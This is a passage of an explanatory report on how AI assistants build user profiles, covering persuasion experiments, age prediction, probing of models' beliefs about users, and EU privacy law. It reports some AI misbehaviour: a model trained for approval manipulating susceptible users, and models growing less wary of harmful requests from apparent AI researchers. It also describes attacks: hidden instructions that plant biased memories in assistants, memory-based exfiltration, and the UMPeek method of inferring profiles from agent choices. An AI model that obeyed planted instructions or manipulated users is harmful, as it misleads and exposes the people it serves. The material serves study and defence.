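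The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. A delta means that the person who wrote the post said their view had changed, perhaps only on a minor point. The accounts also used false identities to support their arguments. One wrote as a rape survivor, another as a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers' sympathy for these invented people may explain some of the effect.

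The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The researchers had also switched from the arguments they first proposed to personalised ones without going back to the university's ethics committee. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit condemned it and said it would pursue legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The best-known field test of personalised persuasion has therefore never been peer reviewed, and its figures come from a draft.

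| Experiment | Size | What the model knew | Effect of personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates with GPT-4 | 900 people | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 detectably outdid people only when it had the facts |
| Political messages | 8,587 people | Demographic and political details | None detected |
| Political conversations | 76,977 people | Personal information, used in several ways | Under 1 point out of 100 |
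| Reddit | Over 1,700 comments | Traits inferred from past posts | 18% of comments succeeded instead of 17% |

### From demographic facts to real histories

An assistant with memory has information about its user that none of these models received. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, gives one group an assistant that remembers their earlier conversations. After each session, a language model updates a summary of the person with what it has learned. It is instructed to record details that are as specific as possible, such as fond childhood memories of eating fondue rather than just a liking for fondue. A restaurant advertising to this person could make much more use of the childhood memory than of their age. The large experiments on political persuasion therefore cannot rule out that profiles like this have a bigger effect.

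*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes software trained to search a person's history for useful details and write a profile that helps predict which arguments will persuade them. If such predictions become accurate, a persuader could discard weak arguments before the person sees any.

*MERIT* (2026) builds this kind of knowledge into an agent that sells insurance. The agent holds a series of conversations with each persona, about one a year, and keeps four kinds of memory: a summary of what happened, an estimate of how persuadable the persona is, a record of which strategies worked, and an account of how the persona negotiated and what concessions followed. Before it replies, it also retrieves the eight most relevant notes from earlier experience on how to act. Unlike an ordinary profile, which predicts what Marta wants, this one predicts how to get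 her to say yes, so it could be very accurate and still help the agent sell her a policy she doesn't need.

Such an agent could already operate in consumer products. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which talk on a business's behalf to people who click its ad in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that when a user messages a business through an ad, the business sees only those messages, so it does not receive the user's ChatGPT profile. The agent might still have its own notes on which offers had worked before on a returning customer.

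### Memories planted by outsiders

OpenAI says advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers. Some businesses have tried to influence assistants' answers without buying ads, by planting entries in the memories that assistants store about users. Microsoft's security researchers described the practice in February 2026 in *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit*. Websites offered a button that promised to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it also gave the user's assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

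Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. They counted attempts, so the figures do not show how many assistants stored an entry or how many people followed a biased recommendation. The companies were mostly ordinary businesses looking for customers, which suggests that the technique is easy and that marketers may not regard it as an attack.

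Once stored, such an entry can look just like one of the user's own preferences. Suppose Marta's assistant has stored that a certain lender is reliable. If she later asks where to borrow money, it may recommend that lender as though it were following her wishes. She would see no sponsored label, because the assistant would have no record that a business was behind the suggestion. This is deliberately caused profile drift, and a record of where each entry came from would make it much easier to find.

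Microsoft said it had added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported. It advised users to check where a link leads before clicking it and to review what their assistant has stored. OpenAI faced a related problem in 2024, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an untrusted source could plant a lasting memory in ChatGPT. OpenAI at first closed his report without treating it as a security flaw. Rehberger then demonstrated that a planted memory could send a user's later conversations to an outsider. OpenAI blocked that route, but untrusted text could still create memories.

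### Free services and relevant ads

The companies' main argument is that ads fund access for people who cannot or will not buy a subscription. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, while ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar a year per user, although many users see no ads. The revenue is substantial for a business less than seven months old, but it can cover only part of the cost of a free service.

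This argument is stronger for ads in general than for ads based on profiles. OpenAI launched in the European Economic Area with contextual ads alone, so it evidently considered them worth selling. The company has not said how much more a personalised ad earns, so it is unclear whether free access depends on using people's memories.

The companies also argue that the ads can be relevant. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that someone looking for recipes might welcome an ad for meal kits. Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, gave a similar example in Roytburg's article, of a person planning a family holiday who sees ads for hotels. OpenAI also reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. Such measures might miss a subtle problem, just as people's ratings in PRISK did not reflect that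 profiles had made the answers less balanced.

Advertisers' results can include sales that their ads did not cause. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers spent 15.3% less to gain each customer through ChatGPT than through search ads. That figure covers customers whom software credits to an ad, and some of them would have joined anyway. Suppose 100,000 people see an ad and 300 buy the product, while 240 buy it in a matching group that never saw the ad. The ad caused 60 sales. Now suppose the advertiser uses profiles to find people who already want the product, and 600 buy after seeing the ad, compared with 540 in a matching group that did not see it. The number of buyers has doubled, but the ad has still caused only 60 sales.

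A measurement firm found that ads in ChatGPT caused additional sales for Dose, a wellness brand. This doesn't show that user profiles contributed to those sales, because that would require comparing personalised ads with contextual ones.

### Vulnerable moments and lock-in

Critics worry about what a company can learn when someone is lonely, frightened or short of money. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that chatbots create an "illusion of privacy" that leads people to confide things they would never post. She also fears that a chatbot might start to encourage users to disclose things that make them easier to target. In October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Meta's policy, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*. They objected especially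 to the lack of an opt-out.

Neither Bender nor the groups showed that Meta had used a chat to exploit someone in distress. However, in 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for an advertiser, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state.

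A small average effect in a persuasion experiment can include large effects on a few people. An average gain of half a point across 1,000 people could mean half a point for each, or 50 points for ten and nothing for the rest. The second pattern would matter far more if the ten were people in crisis. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to win approval mainly manipulated the few simulated users who were susceptible.

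OpenAI says its software keeps ads out of conversations in which the user seems emotionally vulnerable. To do this, the software has to detect vulnerability, so users depend on OpenAI to use that ability only to protect them. It can also be unclear whether a subject is sensitive. Someone who asks for low-calorie recipes, and might be shown an ad for WeightWatchers' weight-loss programmes, may be planning a week's meals or struggling with an eating disorder. A filter that checks only the current request could easily miss the difference. Past chats might reveal it, but the ad system would then have to use history that the person may want to keep from advertisers.

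The other criticism is that a detailed profile makes it harder for Marta to leave, which is the "strategic moat" that OpenAI described to developers. Advertising increases the incentive to keep her, because each additional conversation can improve the profile and carry another ad. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

So far, the evidence for lock-in is more about companies' incentives than users' behaviour. Google's tool for importing a profile from a rival assistant makes switching easier for information that a user can copy as text. It might not transfer what an ad system had learned from Marta's clicks, and she might not want it to.

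## Profiles users cannot read, and ways to check them

Marta can read and correct ChatGPT's memory summary, but some information about her never appears in a summary like that. ChatGPT estimates whether she is an adult. The language model may also infer things about her from what she writes in a single conversation, without saving them anywhere. A company may store a profile of her as a list of numbers. Researchers have found ways to examine some of this information, but a method that shows what a system has inferred may not show whether the inference affects its answers.

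### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans to find accounts that probably belong to someone under 18. The model uses the same signals that help OpenAI decide who sees ads, such as the user's stated age and hours of activity. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists how long the account has existed and patterns of use over time. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. Someone who works nights may often chat at three in the morning, but OpenAI does not say whether such hours make an account look younger or older.

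If the model classified Marta as under 18, ChatGPT would move her to a version for teenagers. It would stop showing her ads and restrict graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Her account would stay active, and she would receive an email and a prompt to verify her age. ChatGPT also applies these restrictions when the model's prediction is uncertain or it has too little information.

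To appeal an age guess based on when and how she chats, Marta would send a live selfie or a photo of her identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Users in Italy may need to send both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. OpenAI then stops predicting her age. Opting out in advance is harder because the settings page does not offer verification to accounts already classed as adult, though those users can email OpenAI to object.

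The settings page shows whether ChatGPT treats an account as under or over 18, but not which signals led to that result or how confident the model was.

OpenAI admits that age prediction is "not perfect", but neither page gives an error rate. Even a fairly accurate model could misplace many adults if adults far outnumber minors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of a million accounts belong to minors, and that the model correctly classifies 90% of minors and 95% of adults. It would put 45,000 minors in the teen version, along with 5% of the 950,000 adults, or 47,500 people. The share of adults in the teen version would be

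47,500 / (47,500 + 45,000) = 51%

So the model could classify 19 out of 20 adults correctly, and most people in the teen version could still be adults. The table compares this model with a more cautious one, again using assumed figures.

| Assumed accuracy | Minors missed | Adults misplaced | Adults' share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of minors, 95% of adults | 5,000 | 47,500 | 51% |
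| 98% of minors, 85% of adults | 1,000 | 142,500 | 74% |

Restricting doubtful accounts moves the results towards the second row. In this example, it protects 4,000 more minors but wrongly restricts 95,000 more adults. That may be a reasonable trade-off, since an adult can appeal and a missed 13-year-old gets no protection. But nobody outside OpenAI can judge this without the real figures. Appeals would not provide those figures, because a teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to complain.

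### Reading a model's picture of the user

A language model can adapt to someone without a stored profile. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the dollar exchange rate. A model that infers that the user is French will answer in euros.

Researchers look for such inferences in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a trait from these numbers. To build one, researchers record the activations for many conversations with people whose trait they know, then find the weights that best separate one group from the other. For a new conversation with activations h, the probe calculates

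score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, (2, −1), with weights (0.8, 0.5) and a constant of −0.3. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives a 69% probability that the user has, say, a university degree. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the calculation is the same.

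Researchers can also use the weights to change the estimate. Subtracting twice the weights from the activations gives (0.4, −2) and lowers the probability to 27%. If the model then writes as it would for someone without a degree, this pattern in the activations probably affects its answers.

In 2024 a Harvard team used probes to build a dashboard for Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The dashboard showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on test conversations. In a small user study, participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control.

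*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same team, found similar patterns in several open models. The researchers changed the models' estimates of the user while the models answered 120 requests. This had the same effect on the answers as stating the information in the prompt. As the researchers raised the estimate of socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the models suggested changed step by step.

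The team trained its probes on conversations in which ChatGPT and Llama played users of different ages, genders and backgrounds. It originally included non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated conversations and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. A dashboard built on these probes would therefore classify every non-binary user as male or female.

### Whether a probe measures more than the wording

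A probe can be accurate without having found a conclusion the model reached about the user, because the conversation may contain clues so obvious that even a simple program could classify it. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training a simple classifier on short sequences from the text of the Harvard team's conversations, with no access to Llama's activations. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate, about the same as the probes.

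Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it uses:

share of room used = (probe accuracy − text accuracy) / (1 − text accuracy)

If a text classifier scored 95% and a probe 96%, the probe would have gained one of the five percentage points available, or 20%. If the classifier's true accuracy were one point higher, the probe would have added nothing. Because the probe had so little room to improve on the classifier, Garg concludes that the measured accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. The test was too easy to show either, since the role-played users had been written to reveal their traits.

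The experiments that change the activations are better evidence because they test influence instead of accuracy. But raising the activations linked to socioeconomic status might make a model write about expensive things in general, regardless of its profile of the user. The Harvard team also tested its probes on Reddit comments by real people and identified their gender 89.5% of the time. That shows the probes work beyond role play, but it is hard to say how much the activations contributed without a text classifier's score on the same comments.

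### Weaker results from real conversations

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used more than 34,000 conversations between real people and chatbots, and trained probes on two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. On the F1 scale, where 100 is perfect, the best probes scored about 70 when choosing between two equally common groups and about 40 when choosing among all the groups in the data. The researchers also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' traits from about 7,500 of the conversations. For five of the seven traits, it did no better than always picking the most common answer. Kimi K2.6 guessed too often that users were male, aged 18 to 34 and native speakers of English.

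The researchers then added questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of each conversation. The models' advice differed little between demographic groups. The largest significant gap in recommended salary was $571, while recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. These differences came mainly from what people had been talking about, with luxury travel leading to higher recommendations and budgets or job hunting leading to lower ones.

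If Marta asked for cheap recipes and then, in the same chat, what salary to request for a new job, the model might suggest a lower salary because of the recipes. A dashboard showing her age, gender and education would not show this. Groups can also get different answers because they discuss different topics. Younger users talked more about job hunting, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, but this helped only with political questions.

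These results are for single conversations. An assistant with months of history has more information to use. In the Indian study, a model given people's ChatGPT histories predicted their education fairly well.

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argue that a check should aim to recover what the model assumes about the user, even when the assumption is wrong. They call this assumption a revealed belief and estimate it by asking the model follow-up questions. For example, a model that sends someone to an office in Tokyo to renew a driving licence has apparently assumed that the person lives in Japan. The team then trained a second model, a decoder, to answer ordinary questions about the user from the first model's activations. Unlike a linear probe, the decoder can answer questions about traits that were not in its training data.

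On a filtered set of real conversations, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. The decoder was therefore a better guide to the model's assumption than to the user's actual gender, as a check on the model should be. But the test with real conversations covered only gender and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the follow-up questions often distorted the result. When the researchers asked for a story about the user, for instance, the main character was almost always female.

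A model can also represent a trait without using it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers gave a model requests that varied in gender-associated language style and in the name at the end. Probes identified the gender of the name up to 72% of the time, but changing the name did not affect the answers. Changing the language style did, and probes detected that style with over 97% accuracy. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), users' race and gender affected models' internal estimates of their expertise but mostly did not affect the reading level of the answers. Socioeconomic status affected both the estimates and the reading level.

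### Profiles stored as numbers

Companies can store a user's history as an embedding, a list of numbers in which no single number has to represent a fact such as Marta's diet. *Scaling User Modeling* (2023) describes how Meta creates embeddings of users for its advertising systems, which include hundreds of models with different requirements. Assistants can use embeddings too. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one design that turns 50 events from a user's history into 16 embeddings, which a language model can process alongside the prompt.

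Developers value this compression because it saves computing power and may protect privacy. A profile without the user's original words gives an attacker less to steal. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing full records with summaries of key facts reduced the exact recovery of planted secrets by 64–76%, with almost no loss of useful recall.

The company that holds the embeddings could train probes to find out which traits the embeddings reveal. It would need examples from people whose traits it knew, and it would find only the traits it looked for. Marta has neither the embeddings nor the examples, so she would have to make inferences from what the system does.

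### Inferring a hidden profile from an agent's choices

Li and colleagues designed UMPeek as an attack that infers what an agent has retained about its user from the agent's choices. The attacker is someone the agent deals with in its ordinary work, such as a colleague or a caterer, and has no access to the user's account or the agent's memory.

Suppose a colleague organising a workshop exchanges messages with Marta's agent. The method looks for choices that the request left open:

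| Request | Agent's choice | What the colleague can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a restaurant for dinner with Marta | A vegetarian restaurant | Marta may be vegetarian |
| Suggest a restaurant again | Another vegetarian restaurant | The first choice was probably not a fluke |
| Choose the workshop catering | A vegetarian menu | The same explanation fits a different task |
| Order the chicken menu | The chicken menu | Nothing, because the request settled the matter |

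If the agent had chosen a meat-heavy menu when the request didn't specify the food, the colleague would have dropped the claim. UMPeek uses each answer to decide which request to send next, favouring requests that could distinguish between competing explanations. It accepts a claim only if a visible choice supports it and no comparable choice contradicts it. A claim based on a recommendation also needs support from another answer.

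The researchers tested UMPeek on about 49,000 cases, using three systems that supply an agent with memories. They scored how well its claims matched what the agent had retained:

F1 = 2 × matches / (facts retained + claims made)

If an agent retained four relevant facts and the attacker made five claims, three of them correct, the score would be 6/9, or 0.67. UMPeek averaged 0.62 with up to 16 follow-up requests, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.10. Choosing the requests well mattered more than sending many. In a smaller, balanced sample, UMPeek scored 0.65, while a fixed sequence of about as many requests scored 0.28.

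UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. The researchers tested each service on 20 facts they had confirmed it retained, allowing three requests per fact. UMPeek averaged 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the next best attack, though the difference on Google's service was inconclusive. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced a list of good photography spots, from which UMPeek correctly inferred an interest in travel photography.

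In the balanced sample, more than a third of UMPeek's claims did not match the agent's information, although the scoring compared words and may have rejected some correct paraphrases. UMPeek also does not compare the agent with a version that has no profile, so an agent that offered everyone vegetarian catering would pass the tests in the table and make Marta look vegetarian whatever she ate.

The method assumes that the profile does not change during the attack, but ChatGPT's background process can rewrite a profile at any time. It also cannot find information that never affects a visible choice. If Marta's profile contained a wrong note about her health, requests about restaurants might never reveal it. The researchers argue that UMPeek should work however a system stores its profile, because it only examines behaviour. But the three systems in the main experiment supplied stored memories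 or a graph of facts, so the results do not show how well UMPeek would work on embeddings.

The attack is difficult to block because it infers the profile from the same personalised choices that make an agent useful. Two defences that screened each response left UMPeek with about 65% and 90% of its original success after 16 follow-ups. A third compared each choice with what the agent would have done without the profile and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced the attack's average score to 0.19, but the agents also did worse at personalised tasks. A company that adopted such a defence would make its agents harder for both attackers and independent auditors to read.

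### What each check can establish

Suppose Marta suspects that an inference about her finances affects which hotels her assistant recommends. She, the company or an independent auditor could investigate in several ways.

| Check | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the profile | Stored entries, embeddings or activations | That the system holds or encodes the inference | Whether the inference affects the recommendations |
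| Change one attribute and compare answers | A way to edit the profile or the prompt | That the attribute affects the recommendations | Attributes that nobody thought to change |
| Infer the profile from behaviour | Repeated ordinary requests | Which inference best explains the choices | Information that has not affected a choice, and the system's general habits |

Comparing answers gives the most direct evidence that an inference matters, but it takes more than two requests, because models often answer the same question differently. Imagine that an auditor asks for hotels 200 times with the note about money and 200 times without it. The assistant recommends a budget hotel first in 120 of the answers with the note (60%) and 80 of the answers without it (40%). The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

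√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.049

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 30 points, so the note almost certainly has an effect. With only ten requests of each kind, the same percentages would give an interval from about −23 to 63 points, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

Many audits swap a name or add a sentence such as "I am a woman", which can miss bias triggered by how a user writes. In *It's How You Ask*, the model responded differently to different writing styles, but an audit that swapped only names would have found no bias. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which stating a user's group affected the answers differently than a conversation written by a member of that group did. Finding no bias with a name swap is therefore weak evidence about how the assistant treats real users who never mention their gender.

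People outside the company cannot inspect the activations of closed models, but they can also make this kind of comparison. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used it in *User awareness in frontier models* to study how recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, respond to a user's identity. Some coding tools include the user's email address in the model's input. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and between people. A safety researcher who tests a model under their own name may therefore see behaviour that other users would not.

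The company could combine the checks in the table by finding the note about money in Marta's profile, removing it and comparing the recommendations before and after. If they stayed the same, it could look for other causes, such as the cheap recipes in the current conversation. An outside auditor would usually have to work back from the recommendations.

### Personal data in audits

Auditing an assistant for hidden profiles can itself invade users' privacy. To learn what an assistant infers about real people, researchers may have to read intimate conversations, and a successful probe or decoder produces a new list of guesses about those people. Li and colleagues published the code for UMPeek so that developers can test their defences, but they acknowledge that others could use it to spy on real users.

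Data donation lets people choose whether to take part. Dash and colleagues used it to study ChatGPT's saved memories, and Jain and colleagues used volunteers' conversations to study sycophancy. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they cannot consent for everyone they mention. If Marta donated her chats, they might include details about her patients.

Researchers can avoid much of this by inventing the users. Li and colleagues tested the commercial services with synthetic histories in accounts they controlled. They asked the companies for permission and got no reply, but Google's and Amazon's published rules allowed customers to run such tests. Synthetic data can still draw on real people. One of the four collections in the main experiment took its users' demographic details from participants in an earlier study and generated the rest.

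Synthetic users can also reveal their traits more clearly than real users do. Garg's simple text classifier identified the traits of role-played users with over 90% accuracy, whereas the probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained and tested on real conversations did much worse. An audit with synthetic users could therefore overestimate how much an assistant infers about ordinary people. It is better suited to testing whether a trait can change the assistant's answers at all. Researchers could then use a smaller number of donated histories to estimate how often that happens in practice.

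Donation works only for data that people can obtain. Marta can export her chats, but she cannot donate an embedding that a company has not given her. Whether she could demand the embedding or an explanation of how the company used it depends on the law.

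## What the law requires of profiling, and what it leaves open

Suppose Marta asks her AI assistant to help her apply for a head nurse job and mentions that she has been putting it off for weeks. The assistant saves the note "User has a fear of failure", though Marta may just have been busy. Dash and colleagues found an entry much like this in a real ChatGPT profile. What Marta can do about the note depends mainly on where she lives and what the company uses it for.

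### How EU law classifies the note

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses such information to evaluate someone, in particular to analyse or predict their work performance, finances, health, preferences or behaviour. The note that Marta fears failure is a product of profiling because the system evaluated her to write it, which it didn't do when it saved her statement that she is vegetarian. An embedding that encodes the same conclusion as the note is also personal data if the company can link it to her.

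These rules apply even though the company wrote the note itself. In a ruling on credit scores, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that a company's duty to inform people about data they did not supply covers data it generates about them. A general privacy notice can usually meet that duty, so Marta may learn that the company makes inferences without learning that it has just made this one.

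Data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other subjects have stronger protection. Companies may not process them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The note about Marta mentions no illness, but the Court has held that data not sensitive in themselves can count as sensitive because of what people could deduce from them. Its 2022 ruling in case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court treated publishing the name as processing sensitive data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

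Under two later rulings, this protection can apply even when an inference may be wrong. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the Court held that it applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying them for someone else. Marta may likewise have asked for cheap recipes on someone else's behalf. If her request had been about health, that uncertainty would not remove the protection under the Court's reasoning.

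A fear of failure is probably an ordinary trait, but "User sees a therapist about a fear of failure" would be health data. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a profile that combines the fear with poor sleep and questions about beta blockers. Companies would need an exception for a large part of most profiles if every combination that might hint at an illness counted as health data. But if only explicit statements counted, a company could avoid the rule by storing the hints and letting the model infer the illness each time.

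### Why a prediction is hard to correct

The GDPR gives Marta several rights over the note, each with its own limit.

| Right | What Marta can request | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the note and of other data about her | Trade secrets and other people's data may restrict the copy |
| Correction | A change to anything inaccurate | Hard to apply to an opinion |
| Erasure | Deletion, for instance after she withdraws consent | The company may keep data that it has another legal ground to process |
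| Objection | An end to use for direct marketing, with no reason given | For most other uses, the company can cite compelling grounds to continue |
| Portability | A machine-readable copy of data she provided | Does not cover what the company inferred |

Correction works well for factual mistakes. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend. The software then concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. The user can show that this is wrong, and the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. But Marta has no comparable way to show that she does not fear failure.

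The note may be false as a description of Marta, but it is still a true record that a model drew this conclusion in December. It might also be statistically sound as a prediction that people who write such messages tend to fear failure, even if she is an exception. In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, European data protection authorities discuss a similar case, in which a surgery's computer puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. They say the classification is not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient may add a statement to the record.

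The Court ruled on opinions in 2017, in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had asked to see his exam script. It held that the examiner's comments were personal data about him, but that he could not use the right of correction to fix his wrong answers. Accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting the data, and an exam script is supposed to record what the candidate knew that day. This reasoning helps Marta somewhat. Her assistant keeps the note to give her suitable answers, so a note that misdescribes her does not serve that purpose, even if it correctly records the model's guess.

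A good correction might therefore read "Inferred from one message in December 2026; Marta disagrees". The GDPR doesn't prescribe that wording, and a model might still treat the fear as real. Erasure is often more practical because Marta may not have to prove anything about her character. However, the software could infer the fear again from a chat that remains.

Marta's right to object to profiling depends partly on the legal basis the company chooses. She can object when the company relies on its own legitimate interests, a common basis for analytics and product improvement. If the company instead argues that it needs the profile to fulfil its contract with her, the general right to object does not apply, but she can still refuse the use of her profile for direct marketing.

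### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR's strictest rule on profiling is that a company may not normally leave a decision about someone entirely to software if the outcome has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The rule has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

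Many companies, such as the German credit agency SCHUFA, sell a score and leave the decision to the customer. SCHUFA puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions, but they could not explain the score either because they did not have the details.

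In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. Without this ruling, the applicant could have had a right to an explanation only from the lender, even though the scoring company had the explanation and the lender did not.

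The same could happen with an AI profile. Suppose a recruitment service reads Marta's profile with her permission and sends the hospital a leadership score, lowered by the note about fear. If the hospital rejects nearly everyone below 65, the service has probably made an automated decision, even if someone at the hospital signs the rejection letter. But suppose Marta's own assistant reads the note and keeps suggesting less senior posts. Any one suggestion is unlikely to count as significant. Over a year, the suggestions might affect her career more than one rejection would, but the rule offers no obvious way to assess their combined effect.

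The *Dun & Bradstreet* case concerned what a company has to explain about an automated assessment. A mobile operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Contrary to the assessment, the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

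The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not use either to contest the result. An Austrian expert had recommended disclosing the formula and the value that each factor received. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the outcome. For Marta, that could be "Without the note about fear of failure, your score would have been 71 instead of 58, above the hospital's cut-off of 65." This matches the auditor's test of removing one entry and comparing the results, and a company could provide it even for a model whose inner workings it does not understand.

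Companies also cannot refuse such a request just by calling the information a trade secret. They must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's rights. The clear right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions with significant effects, so the ruling does not cover most of what an assistant does. Although Marta can obtain the note about her fear, she has no equally clear right to learn which of last month's answers it changed.

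### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has two bans that could apply when someone uses a profile against its subject. Both took effect in February 2025. The maximum fine for violating either ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A system breaks it only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the ban without intending these effects.

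The other ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A fear of failure is not covered unless it is part of a disability. If Marta really were poor, a system that exploited her poverty might fall under this ban.

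An agent might read the note and sell Marta a €40 coaching course by telling her that nurses who hesitate rarely get a second chance. If the claim is untrue, the technique is deceptive, but losing €40 would probably not count as significant harm. If the agent came back every week until she had borrowed €4,000, a regulator would have a much stronger case.

The regulator would also have to show that the technique changed people's decisions. Comparing people who saw an ad with a matching group who did not can show how many sales the ad caused, but not which buyers would otherwise have kept their money. This kind of evidence could still help a regulator, because the ban applies to effects on groups as well as individuals. It would be less useful to Marta, who would want to prove what happened to her.

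### Whether the Digital Services Act reaches assistants

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms such as Facebook. A platform must explain the main factors its recommender system uses and any options for changing them. It may not target ads using profiling based on sensitive data, and it may not use profiling at all to target ads at users it is reasonably certain are minors. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.

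These rules would protect Marta well if they applied to her assistant, but in most cases they probably don't. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. Facebook posts meet that definition, but a private answer about lentils does not. Protection can therefore depend on where an ad appears. The platform rules would apply if Meta chose an ad for Marta's Facebook feed based on something she had told its assistant, but they might not apply if the same ad appeared below a private answer in a standalone assistant.

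Search is a partial exception. Some of the DSA's strictest duties apply to search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. A designated search engine must assess systemic risks and offer recommendations without profiling, but it isn't subject to the DSA's ban on using sensitive data for ads, which covers only online platforms.

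### Two EU proposals that could change this

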